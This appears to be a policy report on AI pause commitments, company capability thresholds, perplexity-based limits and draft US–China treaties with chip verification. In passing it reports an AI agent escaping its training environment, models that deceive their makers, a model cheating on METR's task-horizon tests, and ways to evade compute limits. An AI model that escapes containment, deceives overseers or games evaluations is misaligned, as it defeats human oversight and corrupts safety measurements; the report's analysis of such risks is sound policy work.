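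*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that developers have got used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. It proposes that they act on the thresholds they would have written in 2020, such as a model that seems to deceive its makers or breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that the companies should pause. However, it is easy to choose conditions in hindsight that have already occurred, and no company made those promises in 2020. The argument still exposes a weakness in company commitments, because a company that approaches its own threshold can move it without asking anyone, while a party to a treaty would normally need the others' consent.

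Both companies have nevertheless stopped work at times. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an AI agent's escape from its training environment. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Neither company said it paused because a model had crossed a capability threshold. The record suggests that developers will accept delays but provides little evidence that a promise written in advance can make them stop when they would rather continue.

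### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One threshold has had something close to a real test. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

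In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in Anthropic's private report was just below two, and the company added that the true figure was plausibly above two. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

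| Evidence | Speed-up | Is it above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public statement, August | Below 2 | No |
| One indicator in its private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | Just below |
| Benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertain |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but possibly 1.3 to 3 | Uncertain |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 | Yes, but for individual work |

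The benchmark and staff figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They show that the measured acceleration depends heavily on the choice of measure, since staff may work much faster on their own tasks while experiments or computing power still limit the company's overall pace. It also depends on whether the definition counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, so a total acceleration factor of 2 would fall to 1.8 if only AI's part of the increase counted.

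Outsiders could not have determined from the public models whether AI progress had accelerated, because someone could still argue from those models that, apart from a single jump, it had not. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included newer internal models.

Anthropic later said that it met the threshold. METR's review may have helped, since it publicly challenged the company's finding. But Anthropic had invited METR and could remove confidential information from its reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the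 company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security seems to apply to companies too.

A clearer rule would specify what to do when the estimate is close to the threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a duty that begins when the best estimate reaches 2 would not yet apply, but a duty that begins when the company can no longer rule out 2 would. The second rule works better as an early warning, especially if the duty is to improve security, because doing so does limited harm if the alarm is false.

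### When the scoring method decides

Benchmarks produce a number that can serve as a trigger, but the number depends on how testers run and score them. In June 2026 METR estimated the task horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A task horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model sometimes cheated on the tests, and METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how it scored the cheating.

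A trigger at 24 hours would not have fired on the first figure but would have on the other two. If task horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. METR also considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 24 hours would be a bad trigger even if no model cheated.

The right score depends on what the trigger is for. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but a safety inspector may not want to, because a model that finds a way around the rules of a test has shown an ability that could be dangerous elsewhere.

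In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under its standard set-up. On the same day the model scored 99.9 per cent under a set-up that included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage information during a task. The model would have met a treaty threshold of 80 per cent only under the second set-up.

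The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, because each model gets the same help. The higher score matters more for a safety trigger, because users can build better set-ups too. Karnofsky likewise advised testers to make a serious effort to get a model's best performance. The best known score can still rise after release if somebody finds a better method, and by then it may be too late to withdraw the model. Drafters therefore need to specify the set-up and scoring in advance, leave a margin for later improvements, and require new tests when better methods appear.

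### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 both companies proposed new conditions for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace overall. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

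The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, but exempts safety work. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

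The waiting period starts when a training run ends, which is easier to identify than a dangerous capability. People then have time to study the model before it affects the next one. The waiting period could also limit how quickly developers produce new generations. The table gives the largest number of generations possible in a year, assuming that developers can't begin work on a new generation until the last one is allowed to help.

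| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The 90-day wait makes a moderate difference while models take months to build and a much larger one if AI cuts that to days. It limits developers to about four generations a year, however fast the work becomes. The assumption that work stops during the wait favors the proposal, because people and older models can continue working. The rule also does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

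A common rule would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. If only the leader waits 90 days, it could lose a three-month lead, but if everyone waits, their order need not change. This is a good reason for Anthropic to want a law, although critics such as the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam suspect that established companies also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei's law would not make Chinese developers wait. He proposes to slow them mainly through export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

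Amodei would also make further progress conditional on meeting required safety thresholds. Karnofsky's trigger is a dangerous capability that starts a duty, whereas a safety threshold is a relaxation condition that the developer must meet before continuing. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to define adequate safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell what a model may become capable of, so reviewing models case by case could give dangerous work official approval. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Amodei's proposal by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

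### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

In OpenAI's proposal of the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI systems may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

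Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

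OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
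| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked the arrival of abilities nobody designed. It could therefore be used to anticipate new abilities before anyone knows what to test for. Treaties about unknown capabilities face the same problem of not knowing what to test for. He proposes a first limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

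He also lists four difficulties. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not reflect progress made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Finally, because some text is inherently unpredictable, perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity would accompany larger increases in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would permit ever larger increases.

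The third difficulty has already arisen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity-based score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly through reasoning and other later training. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Developers who agreed to such a limit would also have reason to put more effort into the training stages it doesn't measure, as Japan built the small carrier *Ryūjō* to stay outside a tonnage limit. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations as well. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought a perplexity limit would still be better than a limit on computing power, which misses gains in efficiency.

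Scores are even harder to compare because Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. Rivals can't check the figures or run the same test without that code, and if OpenAI published it, they could train their models on it and spoil the test. Microsoft's AI chief has said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. New capabilities are expected at scores only 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematical model's, so small differences in data could decide whether a trigger fires.

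Pachocki named no first limit. He also did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not fill these gaps in their post eight days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman acknowledged that the proposal was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

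### What a company threshold lacks as a treaty condition

Anthropic's threshold of doubling the speed of research and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks measure different things, and a company can cross one without approaching the other. A treaty would therefore need a shared test, which the parties would have to run under the same conditions on both internal and public models. An independent body could keep the test data secret from all developers, but it would need access to models that companies guard closely.

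The finding would also have to come from an outside certifier with a right to see the evidence. Anthropic's 14-day rule shows the difficulty. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself draws the line between capabilities research and the safety work it exempts, and that nobody outside saw the original date for the training run it postponed. Its share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, so the delay was probably real. Evaluators inside the company could check both, but in Zvi's judgement they do not so far have the full access that employees have, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

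Finally, a company that announces a policy generally owes its rivals nothing. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, no competitor could claim a breach or suspend its own duties in response, as parties to a treaty can under the Vienna Convention. Amodei's proposed law would create a duty to the American government, which could block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will work for such a law. He notes that the only federal bill it has supported, an industry draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Even with a strong American law, the United States would owe China and other countries no duty to keep it in force, and they would have no right to inspect American laboratories. Governments would need an agreement with each other to create such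 duties and rights.

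## Draft AI agreements between states

Researchers have drafted several such agreements, which differ on what developers should do while nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be. In one design, developers continue until someone finds a sign of danger, then pause. In the other, a limit applies from the first day and rises only when the parties meet a condition for relaxing it.

An agreement can allow a model unless auditors judge it dangerous, or prohibit it unless they judge it safe. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose auditors examine ten planned models and judge two dangerous and three safe, but can't reach a conclusion about the other five. Eight models go ahead under the first design and three under the second.

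### Pausing after a sign of danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, follows the first design. It would apply to civilian and military models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Its parties would have to include the United States and China. Government AI safety institutes, which Britain, Japan and several other countries have set up, would choose and revise the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

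Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The institutes could also demand a safety case, in which the developer uses evidence to prove that risks are below a stated level. For comparison, American nuclear regulators want damage to a reactor's core to be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, its government must make sure development pauses.

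The draft does not settle what happens to the five unclear models. It calls for the institutes to be "convinced" that a model is not unacceptably risky, which would stop any model they can't clear, but it orders a pause only after they find the risk unacceptable. Unclear results are likely because small changes to the prompts can change a model's score, and the British institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The draft also doesn't specify what would end a pause, whether a rival's similar model must stop too, or whose finding counts if American and Chinese institutes disagree.

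Governments would give up little by signing such an agreement. They could introduce some of its measures, such as security audits and customer checks by cloud-computing companies, before they agree on how dangerous AI is.

### A limit from the first day

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. They reject waiting for a danger sign because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control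 its use as well as its training.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Some developers had already passed this ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, about 30 models had taken more than ten times as much by 2025. People could keep using existing models under the draft agreement.

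The draft controls training mainly by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴, so a small owner could hardly break the ban by accident. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations, and so break the ban, in less than six hours.

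The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A technical body would run the monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general could change the computing thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the agreement for every party, and a conference would review the agreement every three years.

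The clause on challenge inspections seems to defeat its own purpose. Any party can request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also gather their own intelligence, which may reveal a suspicious site but can't get inspectors inside.

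The agreement has no end date. A party can use the usual "extraordinary events" clause to leave on twelve months' notice, but during those months it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, the others may take "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. The duty to give up chips is meant to prevent an exit like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would work against a small country, but nobody could make the United States or China disable its chips, so Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as giving each a kill switch for the other's clusters or moving important data centres to third countries. These resemble the deposit that states A and B could leave with a custodian.

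MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its example, the two countries first declare that they won't use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. They don't negotiate limits or test ways of checking them until the third stage, and the full agreement follows in the fourth. The early stages require little of either country and can stop at any time, so completing them would reveal little about whether either would accept the third.

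The articles set no conditions for relaxing the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest some elsewhere, including a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that its methods work. The limits stay until the United States and China both agree to loosen them. Agreed Statement D of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used the same default for future weapons.

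### When the limit could rise

Finke looked at eight older treaties and found that none includes a condition for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their exit terms deal almost entirely with a state that wants to leave early. He therefore graded seven possible arrangements for an AI treaty that caps training computation on accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real danger) and sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each state).

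| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
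| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of the grades are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, although he admits that it can be unclear whether the AI, its user or its maker caused the harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025. A condition of no incidents would probably never be met, so the parties would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to count. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

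Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but the parties would need a test for it. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public as a challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first result would have relaxed the treaty's limit too soon.

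Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

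Under this recommendation, the limits lapse unless states agree to extend them, so a state that wants them gone can reject every proposed condition and wait. MIRI's draft has the opposite default, which lets a state that wants the limits to stay do the same. Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of training.

### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

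A large data centre is hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with transmission lines and a substation that are visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary building. Finding small clusters requires sales and customs records, mandatory declarations, inspections and informers.

| What the parties need to know | Main methods | Readiness |
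|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Usable now |
| Who owns the chips | Sales and customs records, declarations, inspections | Mostly usable now, but with gaps for smuggled chips |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site who examine code and data | Possible, but needs access that states have not granted |
| The same, from a distance | Tamper-resistant features in the chips | Needs more research |
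| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Possible, but can easily miss small groups |

Scholefield and colleagues reached a similar ranking in 2025, rating customs and financial intelligence the most feasible methods and features built into chips the least. The order does not seem to have changed much since. In 2026, Finke still planned for a world in which no party could switch off another's chips. An update could add location tracking to existing chips, but their owners could decline to install it, and a government could probably defeat the tracking.

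Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which uses the same chips. Under MIRI's draft, they would check that a training program uses only approved methods. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs need faster connections than most other work. Someone might try to evade this limit by combining small clusters. If they found an efficient way to train across slow connections, eight groups of 16 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about six months. The draft would therefore restrict research on such methods.

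An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" relies on inference-only chips, which can run models but not train them. For example, if a manufacturer built a model's weights into the circuits, the owner could not change them. Inspectors could then check the design and the factory instead of monitoring every workload. The restriction would also remain in place if relations between the parties broke down. But the chips already in use can both run and train models, and a state could withhold some of them. Relaxing the limit would also be expensive because owners would have to replace their hardware.

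States could also try to build the restraint into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Legal scholars have proposed agents that refuse to take actions a particular treaty forbids. If a government depended on such agents for its research, they would not help it with a banned training run, even if it were so far ahead that no penalty could deter it. But the other side would need proof that nobody had retrained the agents, which may be as hard to get as proof about the training run itself. The states would also have to agree on how the agents should interpret the treaty. American officials spent years arguing over the words "other physical principles", and two countries might train their agents on different interpretations.

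### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a fixed limit becomes looser every year:

effective limit after t years = original limit × 3ᵗ

| Years after signing | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth, in FLOP at signing | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Chips that can do what 16 could at signing |
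|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After little more than four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of one H100, so the parties would have to start monitoring them in the fourth or fifth year to maintain the same level of control. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and think it would be wrong.

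This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the gains to 30 per cent a year, the limit would loosen by a factor of less than four in five years, instead of 243. The treaty's limits on large experiments might slow progress below the estimate anyway, since the estimate comes from a period without such limits. But an average can hide large single gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

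The same arithmetic is a problem for Finke's timetable, which gives his organisation five years to propose the conditions for raising the limit. If research continued at the old rate, the limit would loosen 243-fold before the first condition applied.

### China's lag and the timing of a deal

Finke assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Scher and colleagues put the time that the United States could gain by pausing alone at around six months, after which the nearest Chinese company would have caught up. If the United States only slowed down, catching up would take longer:

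months to catch up = lag in months / (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed)

Starting seven months behind, China would catch up in 14 months if American developers worked at half its speed, or in 28 months if they worked at three quarters of its speed. This assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same pace. It might slow, since Chinese developers learn from American models, or speed up if American researchers moved abroad.

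A joint slowdown would preserve the American lead over China. If both countries worked at half speed, a seven-month lag would become 14 months. A joint ceiling like MIRI's would largely remove the lead, because Chinese developers can already train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States would keep the advantage of its existing models but couldn't extend it, and China would get an equal vote on the council. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up the American lead.

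China therefore seems to gain more from signing MIRI's draft early. If the United States expects China to catch up, it should also bargain now, while it still has a lead to trade. If it expects its lead to grow, each month of waiting improves its position without a treaty. American officials seem to expect the lead to grow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

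A seven-month lead can also become more valuable. If an ability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 3.4. If AI speeds up research and the ability doubles every two months, the same lead puts it ahead by a factor of 11. China then has more reason to fear falling behind, and the United States has more reason to refuse an equal deal. A treaty would be easier to agree on before that happens, while each side still has some doubt about who will lead.

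### The case against a pause

Many people who fear advanced AI still oppose a pause, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Bessent has called America's lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

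The argument that a pause is infeasible is strongest against a pause by one country, which MIRI's researchers agree would gain only a few months. The argument against a joint pause depends on verification, because a pause that only honest countries kept would let the others take the lead. The parties could find large data centres but might miss small groups of researchers.

A long pause would delay any medicines or economic growth that better AI might bring. Governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, and inspections could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues concede all of these drawbacks but argue that without a treaty, a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom.

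Another objection is that safety research needs better models. Some developers plan to have AI do much of the alignment research, so stopping at today's level might delay a solution. Scher and colleagues reply that the first models able to do this work may themselves be unsafe, or not good enough to solve the problem quickly, but nobody has shown that either the objection or the reply is right.

How much these burdens matter depends largely on how great the danger is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI surpassed people at all tasks. Someone who accepts that figure can justify heavy burdens to reduce the risk, but someone who puts it at one in a million can't. The survey doesn't settle which estimate is right, because it records opinions about something that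 has never happened.

The treaty itself could also cause a war. MIRI's draft would authorise strikes on countries that never signed it. It justifies these strikes as self-defence, but many states reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. If the intelligence about a data centre were wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, the parties would have attacked a country over a facility used for something else.

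### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have not publicly discussed anything as strict as these drafts. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

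On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue or exchange of testing methods. The main result, according to Bessent, was an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

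Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had been reluctant to add any in September. He did not say what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Meanwhile, competition over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the new rule also limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.

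The two countries have a statement by their leaders and a channel for warnings, which are parts of the first two stages of MIRI's path. They have not announced any exchange of information about chips or advance notice of training runs. The understanding about weapons has no trigger, certifier or inspections, and a government could keep a human "involved" in a decision by having someone press a button. The incident channel may prove more useful because it gives officials a reason to define a serious incident, and a later treaty could use that definition as a trigger.

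### Three events that would test a treaty

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty, either on Finke's terms or on MIRI's, and one of three things happens.

| Event | Finke's terms | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard overtakes the leader | Either can leave on four months' notice and use its chips | Leaving takes twelve months and costs a party its chips |
| A non-party builds a large data centre | Parties can leave in time to respond, if they notice early | Parties can use export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
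| A cheaper training method appears | Nothing lowers the limit unless the parties agree | The technical body can lower it for 30 days, and then either power can block it |

Under Finke's terms, China could overtake the United States, because a cap on computation lets both sides compete through better methods. The United States could then claim that extraordinary events had endangered its interests and leave the treaty after four months. Knowing this, China would expect the treaty to last only while the United States was ahead. Under MIRI's draft, research restrictions should prevent most overtaking, so a sudden Chinese advance would be suspicious. China would have five days to answer an American inquiry, but it could then veto an inspection. The United States might then have to either accept the answer or use force. A better draft would bar the suspected party from voting on its own inspection.

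Finke chose four months with the second event in mind. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a party that gave notice on the day building began could start its own larger training runs as the centre opened. If it noticed the site two months late, it would be two months behind. A planned gigawatt centre would take at least a year, which leaves more time. But withdrawal is a drastic response to one data centre, and the other parties would probably leave as well. An escalator clause like the one the naval powers had would be milder, letting the parties raise their limits in proportion and keep the inspections. That would be an adequate response to an outsider seeking a modest advantage, but useless against one whose model might be catastrophic, since the parties would be adding to the danger. MIRI's draft tries to stop the outsider instead, mainly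 by denying it chips. This could work while a few companies make nearly all of them, provided that Taiwan, where most are made, cooperates.

The more efficient method causes the most trouble. If it needs only a tenth of the computation, Finke's limit becomes ten times too loose, and his terms provide only for raising it. MIRI's draft handles this better, because developers could not use the method in any monitored run until the technical body approved it. An unmonitored run, however, could now achieve what used to take 10²³ FLOP. If the method needed only a hundredth of the computation, 16 unmonitored chips could do in two weeks what the treaty was written to prevent. The director-general could lower the thresholds at once, but the old ones would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the change, and whichever of them had found the method would have a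 reason to refuse.

Under the Iran deal's snapback, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could use a similar default, keeping an emergency limit in force until both powers voted to lift it. Each power would then risk being stuck with a limit it no longer wanted, so both might insist on a say in who becomes director-general.
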